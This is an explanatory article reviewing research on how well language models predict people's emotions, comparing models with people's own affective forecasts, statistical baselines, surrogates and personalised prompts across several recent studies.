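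*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that ranked first in two parts of the competition. In one part, 25 teams estimated the valence (pleasantness) and arousal (activation) of writers' feelings at the time of writing. The winning system asked GPT-5 to name the writer's emotion and converted the answer into ratings of valence and arousal. Its ratings correlated with the writers' own at .67 for valence and .55 for arousal, on a measure that combines differences between people with changes within each person. A simpler system based on an older language model scored .56 and .30.

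The .67 is lower than the roughly .9 that models reach for average ratings of words and pictures, even though these writers were answering a direct question about their feelings. The difference is roughly what one would expect when each rating comes from one person. Some writers also gave the same rating every time or wrote almost nothing, and no model could predict much from their entries.

Seeing other entries by the same writer improved predictions of valence only slightly. In trials with a smaller OpenAI model, Hryhoryeva and colleagues included 15 sample entries with their ratings. The correlation for valence was .65 when the samples came from the same person and .63 when they came from other people. On the final test, however, the system did particularly well on arousal for people whose earlier entries it had seen. This may be because "activated" means different things to different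 people, and past ratings show how a person uses the scale.

The researchers also noticed that the models tended to choose ratings that were too strong, so they told the models to pick the weakest feeling the text supported. With the Reddit posts, by contrast, the models tended to choose mild words. Whether a model exaggerates or plays down feelings seems to depend on how it has to answer as well as on what it has read.

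In the other part of the competition, 14 teams forecast how much each person's ratings would change by their next entry. The text helped little. The table shows how closely the forecasts correlated with the actual changes on the final test.

| Information used for the forecast | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| The person's current rating | .62 | .67 |
| The current rating and the text | .43 | .41 |
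| Recent ratings and a profile of the person's usual pattern, without the text (winning system) | .68 | .68 |

Hryhoryeva and colleagues left large language models out of their final forecasting system because they had not been competitive in the trials. With the better of two prompting methods, a language model scored .47 for valence and .61 for arousal, while a simple calculation from the current rating scored .52 and .61 on the same data.

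The forecasts in the table may look as good as GPT-5's estimates of current feelings, but a forecaster can earn most of that score without any foresight. Someone who rates today as 4 out of 4 cannot go higher and will probably be lower next time, while someone at 0 will probably be higher. Suppose a person's ratings vary around a constant average, with no connection between one and the next. Call the current rating *y*₁ and the next one *y*₂, each with variance σ². The change is *y*₂ − *y*₁, which has a variance of 2σ². A forecaster who predicts a bigger fall the higher the current rating is will achieve a correlation of

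σ² / (σ × √2 σ) = 1/√2 ≈ .71

The forecaster in this example has no information about *y*₂. The real results of .62 and .67 from the current rating alone are close to this figure. The winning system's small improvement is better evidence of skill, but its forecasts of the change in valence were off by an average of 1.12 points, compared with 1.17 for the simple calculation.

This result doesn't show that language models cannot forecast feelings, because the systems had to predict a waiter's next mood without knowing whether his next shift would bring a large tip or an argument with the manager. By contrast, a student who forecasts how she will feel about a low grade knows which event to imagine.

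## Can a model beat a person's own forecast?

No published study of a language model appears to have collected a person's forecast of their feelings, their later report and a model's prediction together. Lench and colleagues collected students' forecasts and later reports but did not use a model, while Suominen had a model's predictions and viewers' reports but did not ask the viewers for forecasts. It is therefore unknown whether a language model can predict people's feelings better than they can themselves.

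Much simpler predictors have beaten people's own forecasts, though, and some arithmetic shows when a language model should be able to do the same.

### Forecasting moods with a formula

In 2024 Takano and Ehring compared people's forecasts of their own moods with those of a Kalman filter, a statistical method that updates an estimate whenever a new measurement arrives. Liepelt (2025), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy Across Different Interval Lengths and Affective Valences*, describes their work and repeats part of it. In its simplest form, the filter takes a weighted average of the person's latest report and its own previous forecast:

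new forecast = *K* × latest report + (1 − *K*) × previous forecast

If the filter forecast a happiness of 50 out of 100 and the person reported 70, a weight *K* of 0.3 would make the next forecast 56. The calculation uses no information about what the person is doing that day.

People made larger errors than the filter when they forecast their feelings hours ahead, for both positive and negative feelings. When they forecast a minute or two ahead, their errors were larger only for negative feelings. One explanation is that people expect to go on feeling much as they do now, whereas the filter gives a passing mood only limited weight.

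The evidence is mixed on whether a model can beat a person's own forecast. For a bachelor thesis, Liepelt asked 30 psychology students to report their feelings five times a day for two weeks and to forecast them three and six hours ahead. Liepelt compared the students' forecasts and those of a filter model with the feelings the students later reported, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the students and the model. Liepelt had aimed for 68 participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

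The filter also had a long record of each person's moods. When someone asks a language model how they will feel about a job offer, the model usually lacks such a record and may have to rely mostly on how people in general react.

### When one number for everyone wins

Suppose a model predicts the same feeling, *m*, for everyone who faces an event. Each person forecasts their own feeling as *f* and later reports it as *e*. A common score for predictions is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and report.

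Each of the model's errors has two parts:

*m* − *e* = (*m* − mean *e*) + (mean *e* − *e*)

The first part is the same for everyone, and the second averages zero across the group. When we square the errors and average them, the product of the two parts therefore disappears, which leaves

model's mean squared error = (*m* − mean *e*)² + Var(*e*)

Var(*e*) is the variance of the reports, or their average squared distance from their mean. The same steps give the error of people's own forecasts:

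people's mean squared error = (mean *f* − mean *e*)² + Var(*f* − *e*)

The first term is the square of the bias that the forecasters share. The second measures how much their individual errors vary. The model can therefore forecast more accurately than people do if their forecasts are biased or inconsistent enough.

Here is an example with five people, for whom the model predicts 6.5.

| Person | Report (*e*) | Own forecast (*f*) | Forecast minus report | Model minus report |
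|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| D | 7 | 9 | 2 | −0.5 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 1 | −1.5 |

The reports have a mean of 6 and a variance of 2, and the model's prediction is 0.5 points from that mean, so its mean squared error is 0.5² + 2 = 2.25. The people's forecasts are 2 points too high on average, and their errors have a variance of 0.4, so their mean squared error is 2² + 0.4 = 4.4, about twice the model's. Any single prediction between about 4.5 and 7.5 would have had a lower mean squared error than these five people's forecasts.

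But the people's own forecasts correlate at .95 with their reports, while the model's predictions don't distinguish one person from another. A counsellor could tell only from the people's forecasts that A and B will be the least happy.

People's error is also easy to correct. Subtracting 2 from every forecast cuts their mean squared error from 4.4 to 0.4, less than a fifth of the model's. But this requires knowing before the event how much to subtract. A model that had learned how people usually react might be more useful for estimating this correction than for replacing the forecasts.

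A model can win even when people's forecasts have no overall bias. The variance of their errors depends on the correlation *r* between forecasts and reports, and on the standard deviation (SD) of each:

Var(*f* − *e*) = Var(*f*) + Var(*e*) − 2*r* × SD(*f*) × SD(*e*)

Var(*e*) is part of both the model's error and the people's, so it cancels out when we compare them. If the forecasts are unbiased and the model predicts the average reaction exactly, the model wins whenever

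*r* < SD(*f*) / (2 × SD(*e*))

When people's forecasts vary as much as their later reports, a model that predicts the average reaction is more accurate than the forecasts if the correlation between forecasts and reports is below .5. The average correlation in Mathieu and Gosling's meta-analysis was .28. At that correlation, people whose forecasts varied as much as their reports would be more accurate if they predicted the average reaction for themselves.

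Their forecasts would still contain some information. Anyone who knew the right adjustment could move each forecast towards the average and reduce the mean squared error to (1 − *r*²) × Var(*e*). With a correlation of .28, this is about 8% lower than the error from predicting the average for everyone.

### Trying the formula on real forecasts

Moeck and colleagues published enough statistics for a rough calculation, although they did not test a model. They analysed the study in which adults forecast their mood for the next day and another about specific unpleasant events. Each morning for two weeks in the second study, 69 Stanford students and alumni described the thing they were least looking forward to that day and forecast how it would make them feel. Each evening they rated how it had made them feel.

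The table gives estimated root-mean-square errors. The last column assumes that the single prediction exactly equals the average report, but a real model would have to guess that average. The weekly forecasts are compared with reports people made in the moment, and the others with evening reports.

| What people forecast | Average overestimate | Correlation with reports | Error of own forecasts | Error of one prediction for everyone |
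|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feeling tomorrow (0 to 100) | 2 | .73 | 15 | 20 |
| Negative feeling tomorrow (0 to 100) | 0 | .74 | 14 | 20 |
| Negative feeling over the next week (0 to 100) | 16 | .59 | 24 | 15 |
| Negative feeling about an unpleasant event that day (1 to 5) | 0.15 | .38 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

People's own forecasts for the next day are clearly more accurate than a model's. Much of their advantage comes from knowing whether they are generally cheerful or gloomy, which varies a lot from person to person. A model could learn this from a few earlier reports. If it predicted each person's average positive feeling for the week, its error would be about 12 points, compared with 15 for people's own forecasts. That average is known only when the week is over, but an average of the first three days should also do slightly better than the forecasts if people's days vary randomly around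 a stable level. This fits the results with the Kalman filter, which also relied on a person's own record.

For the week ahead, the single prediction is more accurate than people's own forecasts, partly because people expected too much negative feeling. Even after subtracting that 16-point bias, their error would be about 18 points. Their forecasts also varied too much. Some people expected a much worse week than others, but the actual differences were smaller.

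The unpleasant events are the most interesting case for language models because people overestimated their negative feelings by only 0.15 of a point, which left little bias to correct. Yet predicting 1.71 for every event would have been more accurate than people's own forecasts. This would still have been true if that fixed prediction had been off by about a third of a point.

Forecasting was difficult partly because people did not know what would happen. In 176 of the 703 evening surveys, participants said the event had not gone at all as they expected. Moeck and colleagues excluded 28 of these surveys because the event had clearly not taken place. A model reading the morning's description could not have foreseen such surprises either, but it might have distinguished a dull meeting from a painful medical appointment, which a fixed prediction cannot do. Participants wrote down what they were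 dreading, so testing this would require only a model's predictions.

### Asking someone who has been there

Another person's experience can also be a more accurate predictor than a person's own forecast. Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues tested this in 2009 with speed dates. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female students each spent five minutes with one of eight men. Before the date, some of the women saw the man's photo and a profile he had written. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him.

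After predicting how much they would enjoy the date, the women received whichever information they had not yet seen, so they all knew the same things when they met the man. Predictions based on another woman's report were off by about half as much as those based on the photo and profile.

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009) quotes the researchers' account of a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel after another student evaluated them. They predicted more accurately when they knew only how someone else had felt about being evaluated than when they had seen the evaluation itself. But independent judges and participants in both experiments believed that information about the event would be more useful than someone else's reaction to it.

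The speed-date comparison included only 25 women's forecasts, so the true reduction in error could be much larger or smaller than half. According to a National Science Foundation grant summary, the researchers later replicated the results with a Korean sample. They also found that people expected reports from friends to be more useful than reports from strangers, though the two were equally useful. This is encouraging for prediction by language models, whose training text comes mostly from people the user has never met.

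Gilbert and colleagues call this method surrogation, because another person acts as one's surrogate. The surrogate does not have to imagine the event, and so avoids the errors people make when imagining it. But people can react differently to the same event. The researchers point out that surrogation works better than imagination when these differences are small and errors of imagination are large, and worse when the opposite is true.

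The error formula leads to the same conclusion. If a stranger is picked at random from a large group, their report and yours both vary around the group's average, so the expected squared difference between them is 2 × Var(*e*). With the average of *k* strangers' reports, it falls to

(1 + 1/*k*) × Var(*e*)

If the five people in the earlier example came from a large group with a variance of 2, using one stranger's report to predict each person's reaction would give an expected squared error of 4.0, slightly below the 4.4 for their own forecasts. Using the average of ten strangers' reports would reduce the expected error to 2.2. Even the group's true average would leave an error of 2, because people differ from one another.

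Gilbert thinks these differences are usually small. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports his prediction that if two randomly chosen people ranked all possible human experiences from best to worst, their rankings would overlap by 99%. He accepts that surrogation works poorly where reactions vary widely, as with people's favourite numbers, but thinks such cases are rare.

The thought experiment may make surrogation look more accurate than it is, because most of the experiences on such a list, like Suominen's clips, are easy to tell apart. People who want to forecast their feelings are often choosing between much more similar options, such as two jobs or two flats.

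### How a model might inherit people's mistakes

A language model's training text contains many accounts by people who have failed exams, changed jobs or ended relationships. If the model's prediction reflects something like the average of these accounts, the model could work like a very large group of surrogates. Its prediction would not depend on imagining the event, and could avoid the random error in any one person's report.

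But the women in the speed-date experiment had a report about the man they were going to meet, which a language model normally lacks. The model may have learned how much people generally enjoy speed dates, but for a particular man it has only the description it receives, much like the women who saw his photo and profile. Surrogation is therefore more promising for common events that are similar for most people, such as failing a driving test, than for events that depend on a particular person or place.

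The accounts may also be unrepresentative. Someone who spends months recovering from a breakup has more reason to write about it than someone who feels fine after a week. The training text also contains fiction, advice and people's own forecasts, such as "I would be devastated if she left". A model that learned from all of these could reproduce the impact bias instead of correcting it. The text includes psychologists' research on the bias too, but that may not be enough to predict how large the bias will be for a particular event.

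Some evidence suggests that models misjudge what makes people happy. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared survey data on people's life satisfaction with estimates from four leading models. The models gave some characteristics more weight than the survey data supported. For example, they overestimated how much people's satisfaction depended on the importance they placed on democracy.

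These results concern life satisfaction rather than reactions to events, and they do not show where the models' errors came from. But a model that exaggerates the importance of one fact about a person's life could make an error much like focalism. For example, it might predict that a promotion will transform a user's week because the user has mentioned nothing else.

Walsh and Ayton (2009) discuss another way to reduce the impact bias, in which people still imagine a future event but also think about how people adapt to it. In research they review on health conditions, exercises that drew attention to adaptation reduced the bias. A chatbot could ask a user to think about adaptation before making a forecast, and the forecast would still include private information that the chatbot lacks. It is not yet known whether this would work better than a prediction from the chatbot.

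### How it feels to win or lose £12

Two studies of small bets come close to comparing people's forecasts and models' predictions with how people actually felt. Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016), in *Models of Affective Decision Making*, analysed ratings from 56 people who gained or lost between £0.20 and £12 depending on which of two shapes they chose. In some rounds, people rated how happy they expected to be with an outcome before choosing a shape, and in others they rated how they felt after choosing. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* asked ten models to rate how gains and losses in the same range would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy).

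Both studies described the strength of a feeling with a curve:

strength of feeling = β × amount^ρ

The number β is the strength of the feeling about £1. The exponent ρ determines how quickly the feeling grows with the amount. If ρ is 1, winning £12 feels 12 times as good as winning £1, but if ρ is close to 0, the two feel almost the same.

For people, ρ was 0.51 for expected feelings and 0.43 for experienced ones, so their forecasts were fairly accurate for small amounts but increasingly exaggerated for larger ones. The average values of β and ρ imply that people expected their feelings about £12 to be about 30% stronger than they were.

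The models' curves depended heavily on how the researchers asked for ratings. Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg, who ran the study, tried three formats with two of the models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, one after another with their earlier ratings visible, or all in a single list. The table compares the models' ratings of gains with people's. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

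| Ratings | ρ | Feeling about £12 compared with £1 |
|---|---|---|
| People's forecasts | 0.51 | 3.6 times as strong |
| People's experience | 0.43 | 2.9 times |
| Kimi K2.5, separate prompts | 0.20 | 1.6 times |
| GPT-5 nano, separate prompts | 0.16 | 1.5 times |
| Kimi K2.5, earlier ratings visible | 0.56 | 4.0 times |
| GPT-5 nano, earlier ratings visible | 0.34 | 2.3 times |
| Kimi K2.5, single list | 0.96 | 10.9 times |
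| GPT-5 nano, single list | 0.98 | 11.4 times |

The models rated small gains almost as strongly as large ones when each amount had its own prompt, but their ratings rose nearly in proportion to the money when the amounts were in a single list. People in the earlier study rated outcomes one after another, so the fairest comparison is with the models that could see their earlier ratings. In that format, GPT-5 nano's curve for gains was about as close to people's experience as people's own forecasts were. This falls well short of beating those forecasts, because only the average shape of the curve was that close, and individual runs ranged from nearly straight lines to curves that jumped to a high rating and then stayed flat.

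The models also differed from people in how they compared gains with losses. People rated a gain about as strongly as an equal loss, both in their forecasts and in their experience. With separate prompts, eight of the nine chat models in the main experiment rated gains more strongly, and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so for all but small amounts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 or more almost at the top of the scale, but equal losses only about halfway down the negative side.

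The models may rate gains more strongly than losses because the training that makes chatbots agreeable encourages them to describe good outcomes very positively. Marks and Vollberg tested a tenth model, a version of Llama 3.1 without this training, and it also rated gains more strongly. This suggests that the pattern comes at least partly from the original training text. Marks and Vollberg consider this evidence preliminary because the model had answered an earlier version of the questions and was no longer available for a second test.

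The difference between gains and losses was much less consistent when the models could see their earlier ratings. Kimi K2.5 no longer showed a significant difference. GPT-5 nano still rated small gains more strongly than small losses, but the pattern reversed above about £10. In a second task, the same two models rated how they would feel if a stock they owned rose or fell by a certain percentage. They again rated gains more strongly in separate prompts, but the difference disappeared in both other formats. Some of the contrast with people may therefore come from asking the models about each outcome separately.

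Both studies also examined whether feelings about outcomes predicted choices between a gamble and a sure amount. People's feelings predicted their choices better than the amounts of money did, and feelings about losses had more influence than feelings about gains when a gamble involved both. The models' ratings of feelings did not reliably explain their choices better than the money did. Most of the models usually took the gamble when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount and refused it when its average payoff was lower.

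None of this measures how well a model predicts a particular person's feelings. The two studies can't be combined into a fair comparison between models and people's own forecasts, because the models received no information about the 56 people and the researchers asked them to answer as if they were participants themselves. Marks and Vollberg suggest testing whether the ratings change when a model reports a user's feelings instead of answering as a participant. Until someone does, people who ask a chatbot how they would feel about losing £10 should know that the answer may change if they also ask about losing £5 and £20 in the same message.

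## Whose reactions do the models miss?

Suppose 100 people lose the same kind of job, and 90 are upset while ten are relieved. A model that predicts "upset" for everyone is right 90% of the time but wrong about all ten relieved people. Predicting the average reaction can keep a model's total error low while producing large errors for people whose reactions are far from the average.

People seem to differ from one another in consistent ways, so a model that always predicts the typical appraisal will tend to repeat its mistakes about the same people. Without this consistency, someone who was relieved to lose a job might react like most people to a breakup or a failed exam, and over many events the model would be about equally accurate for everybody. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, each participant appraised 30 everyday scenarios, and the researchers measured how each person's appraisals differed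 from those of other people who rated the same scenarios. The pattern of differences in one half of a person's scenarios correlated at .66 with the pattern in the other half, and at .69 after the researchers removed differences in how people use rating scales.

### Is one case of guilt much like another?

*Too Categorical to be Human* mainly tested whether models associate each emotion with a narrower range of situations than people do. For example, people can feel guilty about something that was their fault, such as forgetting a friend's birthday, but also about something that wasn't, such as keeping their job when a friend lost his.

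CoRE is a set of 270 scenarios, with 14 to 25 for each of 15 emotions. Each scenario names the emotion to imagine. Eight models rated the scenarios on the same 17 appraisals as the human participants, who all lived in the United States. Seventy-two people took part, and the researchers kept the answers of the 41 who passed their quality checks.

The 17 ratings place each scenario in a 17-dimensional space, much as two coordinates place a town on a map. The guilt scenarios form one cloud of points and the shame scenarios another. The distance between two emotions is roughly how far the points in one cloud would have to move, on average, to turn it into the other. For the distance within an emotion, the researchers repeatedly split its scenarios into two random halves and measured the distance between the halves. If every guilt scenario received similar ratings, this distance would be small.

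The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the 17 ratings. They scored it with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each emotion equal weight. A high score means the classifier finds most of the scenarios for each emotion and rarely applies that emotion's label to other scenarios. Guessing would score about 0.07. The table compares people with two OpenAI models and two Google models, listing the older model first in each pair.

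| Who rated the scenarios | Distance between emotions | Distance within an emotion | Between divided by within | Classifier's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| o4-mini | 5.36 | 2.57 | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.38 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.39 | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 | 0.80 |

All eight models gave scenarios for the same emotion more similar ratings than people did, and rated different emotions further apart. The classifier scored between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models' ratings. In both pairs of older and newer models, the newer model's ratings were more uniform, so general progress in AI does not seem to be solving this problem.

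The score of 0.26 means that people's appraisals of different emotions overlap. They weren't confusing the emotions themselves, because the scenarios told them which emotion to imagine. Using people's ratings, the classifier mistook half of the disgust scenarios for contempt and 47% of the shame scenarios for guilt. Using the models' ratings, it made these mistakes 17% and 23% of the time. A model that separates guilt this clearly from shame might predict that the woman who kept her job blames herself for something she did.

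Some of the difference comes from how the researchers measured it. Each human rating was an average of only about 3.7 people's answers, and a different group rated each scenario, which makes the human ratings more scattered. To check the effect, the researchers added a matching amount of random error to the models' ratings. The ratio in the fourth column then fell to between 1.51 and 1.80 for the eight models, which removes more than half of the gap between people and each model. The classifier's scores fell less, to between 0.52 and 0.69, which is still at least twice the score for people. The models are more uniform than people, but the original distances overstate the difference.

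Averaging the human ratings also limits what the study can show about individuals. The study compares how much appraisals vary from one situation to another, and the researchers say their conclusions do not extend to differences between people in the same situation. They expect that a sample from several countries would have varied more, making the models look even more uniform by comparison, but they did not test this.

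### Can a different prompt add the missing variety?

Naming the emotion in each scenario might have encouraged the models to give a textbook answer. When the researchers removed the name, the models' ratings became more varied but were still less varied than people's. Without the name, the models also took the scenario to be about a different emotion 47% of the time.

Telling the models to answer as someone of a particular nationality made almost no difference to how uniform their ratings were. Giving them a personality, such as a highly neurotic one, made the ratings more varied. But the personalities that increased variety most also moved the ratings further from people's average ratings and from the predictions of appraisal theory.

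The uniformity seems to begin early in training. The researchers examined six versions of Olmo 3, a small model whose developers publish copies from different stages of its training. From the first stage, when the model had only learned to predict text, its ratings within each emotion varied less than people's. The distance between emotions grew most in the next stage, which used a lot of reasoning material. The later training that turns a model into a helpful chatbot had little effect. If larger models develop similarly, developers may have to change the training text itself to make them less uniform.

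Asking a second chatbot is unlikely to help either. The eight models came from different companies, yet their ratings of a given emotion were closer to one another than the ratings of random groups of participants were. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) also found that models generally agreed with one another more than human annotators did when labelling emotions in online posts. If two chatbots tell someone that she must be feeling ashamed, the second answer adds less evidence than a second friend's opinion would.

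### When the model misjudges a whole culture

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *Expressing Social Emotions* that language models can misjudge even Americans. We might expect models to understand Americans better than other people, because models learn from text that comes disproportionately from English-speaking and Western sources. The study compared six models with 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, who had rated how strongly they express various emotions in four everyday situations.

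Engaging social emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, strengthen people's ties to others, while disengaging ones, such as pride and anger, assert their individuality. The Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and the European Americans did the reverse.

The models answered the same questions as if they were European American, Mexican or Chilean. All six rated engaging emotions more strongly for both European Americans and Latin Americans, which was right only for the Latin Americans. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the training that makes chatbots agreeable may favour warm, positive emotions. If so, the models' apparent success with Latin Americans may have little to do with knowledge of Latin America.

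Other results support this doubt. The Latin Americans were more expressive overall, but three of the six models predicted the opposite. All six matched the human results better when the questions for Mexican and Chilean characters were in English instead of Spanish. A Spanish-speaking user may therefore get a less suitable answer by writing in Spanish.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also measured how much of the six-point rating scale the answers covered. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers at point *i*, the effective number of points is

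*N* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

Answers split evenly between two points give an *N* of 2, and answers spread evenly over the whole scale give an *N* of 6. For the European Americans, the average *N* was 4.94 for people's answers and 2.79 for the models' answers. For the Mexicans, the figures were 5.26 and 3.30.

The models' narrow range is sometimes reasonable. Each model answered every question 190 times, knowing only the person's nationality, so it would be sensible to give the same best guess each time. The narrow range becomes a problem when a researcher treats the 190 answers as if they came from 190 people, or when a user mistakes the model's consistency for certainty. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, did not reliably help. It made Qwen 3, from Alibaba, use more of the scale, but its answers then matched the human patterns less well.

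This study is about how strongly people express emotions, and someone can feel angry without showing it, so it is only indirect evidence that models mispredict what people in different cultures feel. Correct cultural averages also wouldn't be enough to predict how an individual will react, since many European Americans are more friendly than proud.

### Can a model tell when people will disagree?

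A model that can't predict who will react unusually might still predict when reactions are likely to differ. Its answers to users could then distinguish events that would upset most people from events that people react to in widely different ways. This requires predicting the spread of people's ratings as well as their average.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models*, tested this on three collections of events that several people had appraised. In the largest, crowd-enVENT, five readers had rated each event. They asked each model for many ratings of each event, then compared the average and variance of its ratings with those of the human ratings.

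The models improved on a simple baseline more when predicting the mean rating than when predicting the variance. Qwen2.5 72B, the best of the four prompted language models, had an average error of 0.85 points for the mean, a third lower than the 1.28 of the baseline, which relied on the majority rating. Its error for the variance was 0.74, about a sixth lower than the baseline's 0.88. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on similar events predicted the mean even better, with an error of 0.67, but its error for the variance was 0.84, barely better than the baseline.

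With only five ratings per event, the human variance is a rough estimate. Three calm people and two anxious ones would produce a different variance from five calm people, so even a perfect model would make sizeable errors on this test. Still, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Ni and colleagues in which models generally struggled to predict human disagreement on several kinds of task other than appraisal.

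### Does a personality profile help?

The obvious remedy is to give the model information about the person. A personality questionnaire takes only a few minutes, and personality plausibly affects how people react. For *Persona-E²*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with known personality scores read 3,111 news stories, social media posts and accounts of everyday life. For each text, they chose the emotion they felt from seven options, including "neutral".

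Yang and colleagues sorted the readers into groups with similar personalities and found that members of a group agreed with one another more than with outsiders. They conclude that personality explains part of people's disagreement. In a group of three, agreement was 61% among members and 35% with outsiders, but this gap shrank steadily as the groups got larger, down to eight percentage points in a group of 11. Agreement can look high in a tiny group even if its members have little in common, because the most popular answer among three people always has at least a third of the votes. Yang and colleagues say they controlled for group size, but the pattern suggests that group size still had some effect.

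Adding personality traits to the prompt did not reliably help models predict these readers' emotions. GPT-5.1 scored 29% without the traits and 27% or 31% with them. Zhou and colleagues also got mixed results when they gave models profiles with personality traits and demographic information. The profiles reduced a small Qwen model's errors in predicting both the average and the variance. They increased a small Llama model's error for the average and barely changed its error for the variance.

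A profile with more relevant details may work better. In *iNews*, Hu and Collier (2025) asked 291 people in the United Kingdom to rate their own reactions to about 50 Facebook news posts each. They also answered questions about their politics, personality, emotional tendencies and trust in the media. The post accounted for only 13% of the variation in how activated people felt (their arousal). Adding 47 facts about the readers raised this to 29%, so these facts accounted for slightly more of the variation than the post did.

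### Past ratings and diaries

Hu and Collier then tested how well models could predict a particular reader's arousal on a scale from 1 to 7. They chose 30 readers and gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, a written description of each post. They varied whether the model also received the reader's profile and 32 of the reader's ratings of other posts.

| Information about the reader | Exactly right | Average error in points |
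|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 1.03 |
| Profile | 36% | 0.91 |
| 32 past ratings | 42% | 0.81 |
| Profile and 32 past ratings | 44% | 0.78 |

Personal information reduced the average error by about a quarter, which is the clearest evidence here that it can improve on a generic prediction. Past ratings helped more than the profile, but the model needed quite a lot of them, and with only four it did worse than with none. The profile improved the predictions of six of the seven models that Hu and Collier tested with written descriptions, but made GPT-4o's less accurate.

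Some of the gain may have little to do with the individual reader. When Gemini received a screenshot of the post instead of a description, it was exactly right 37% of the time without any personal information. The screenshot therefore helped about as much as the reader's profile. The 32 past ratings could also have taught the model how British readers generally use the scale. Hu and Collier did not test this by substituting someone else's ratings. In the valence trials by Hryhoryeva and colleagues, someone else's ratings worked almost as well as the person's own.

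A reader's general tendencies also explain only part of her reactions. In Hu and Collier's statistical analysis, the post and the identity of the reader together left 68% of the variation in arousal unexplained. Some of this is random error, and the rest comes from the particular combination of reader and post, such as a report about a hospital where the reader's mother is a patient. Past ratings can show that someone usually stays calm when reading the news, but they may not help predict which story will upset her.

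A diary could supply this missing context. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, used data from 50 cancer survivors who had answered short surveys about their feelings three times a day for five weeks, written brief diary entries, and let their phones record their movements, sleep and screen use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated whether each person's positive and negative feelings were high compared with their own usual level.

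In one version, Claude received the current diary entry and a fixed summary of other information, including notes on the person's past and examples from other participants. In another, it could look up more information, such as whether the person had moved around less than usual or what they had written on similar days. The table compares both versions with a much simpler classifier that used only the current diary entry and was trained on about 16,000 entries by other participants. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the share of high moments and the share of other moments that the system identified correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

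| System | High positive feeling | High negative feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with a fixed summary | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Claude able to look up more | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Simple classifier trained on other people's diaries | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Claude recognised positive feelings much better when it could request information than when it was given a fixed summary. With the summary, it predicted a high positive feeling only 7% of the time, when the true figure was about 55%. But Wang and colleagues did not test the personal history separately from the other information Claude could request, so it is unclear how much the history contributed. The simple classifier had no record of the person's past, yet it scored only three or four percentage points lower than the better version of Claude. This suggests that most of what can be predicted from a diary entry can be predicted without knowing its author,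 although the comparison was not controlled, since the classifier had learned from far more labelled examples.

Claude also overestimated the survivors' negative feelings, with an average estimate of about 6.2 compared with the 3.2 they reported, and slightly underestimated their positive feelings. It could look up each person's past diary extracts and earlier answers about whether they wanted support, but not their earlier mood ratings. Those ratings might have shown that many of the survivors usually felt better than Claude estimated.

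Claude's confidence ratings were a partial guide to when it was wrong. Across the two kinds of feeling and the two questions about wanting and being available for support, it was right 83% of the time when its confidence was above 0.8 out of 1, and 67% of the time when its confidence was below 0.65. Wang and colleagues did not report whether its confidence was lower for people whose reactions were unusual. If it was not, those people would have no sign that they should doubt its wrong predictions.

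## Does predicting feelings well make a model more helpful?

A chatbot that predicts someone's feelings could use the prediction to choose the reply that should leave the person feeling best, or to help them reinterpret what has happened. It could also tell them how they will probably feel about something in the future, so they can make a better decision. Each use needs a different kind of accuracy, so a model could be good enough for one but not another.

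### Choosing a reply by its expected effect

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has lost his job, and the chatbot could either sympathise or start listing vacancies. To choose well, it only has to predict which reply would help him more, not exactly how bad he feels. If it overestimates his distress by the same amount for both replies, its choice doesn't change. But if it overestimates how much sympathy helps, it may choose the wrong reply.

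In *EmoLLM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, to take the user's likely reaction into account. If a user says he lost his job on Friday, for example, the model first notes that fact and infers what he needs, such as to know he can pay the rent. From these it infers his appraisals, perhaps that he cannot cope, and from the appraisals his emotion, such as fear. It then picks a strategy, such as calming him before discussing practical steps, and writes the reply.

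The researchers first taught the model this sequence using examples written by GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model. They then had it practise in conversations of up to eight turns, with GPT-5 mini playing the user. At each turn, the model wrote four possible replies. It then answered as if it were the user, predicting how a reply would change the user's needs, appraisals and emotions. GPT-5 mini also acted as the judge, and training made the replies that earned higher rewards more likely. The reward for a whole conversation was

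*R* = Σ (*w*₁ × reliability + *w*₂ × reasoning + *w*₃ × prediction − *w*₄ × overthinking) + *w*₅ × emotional gain

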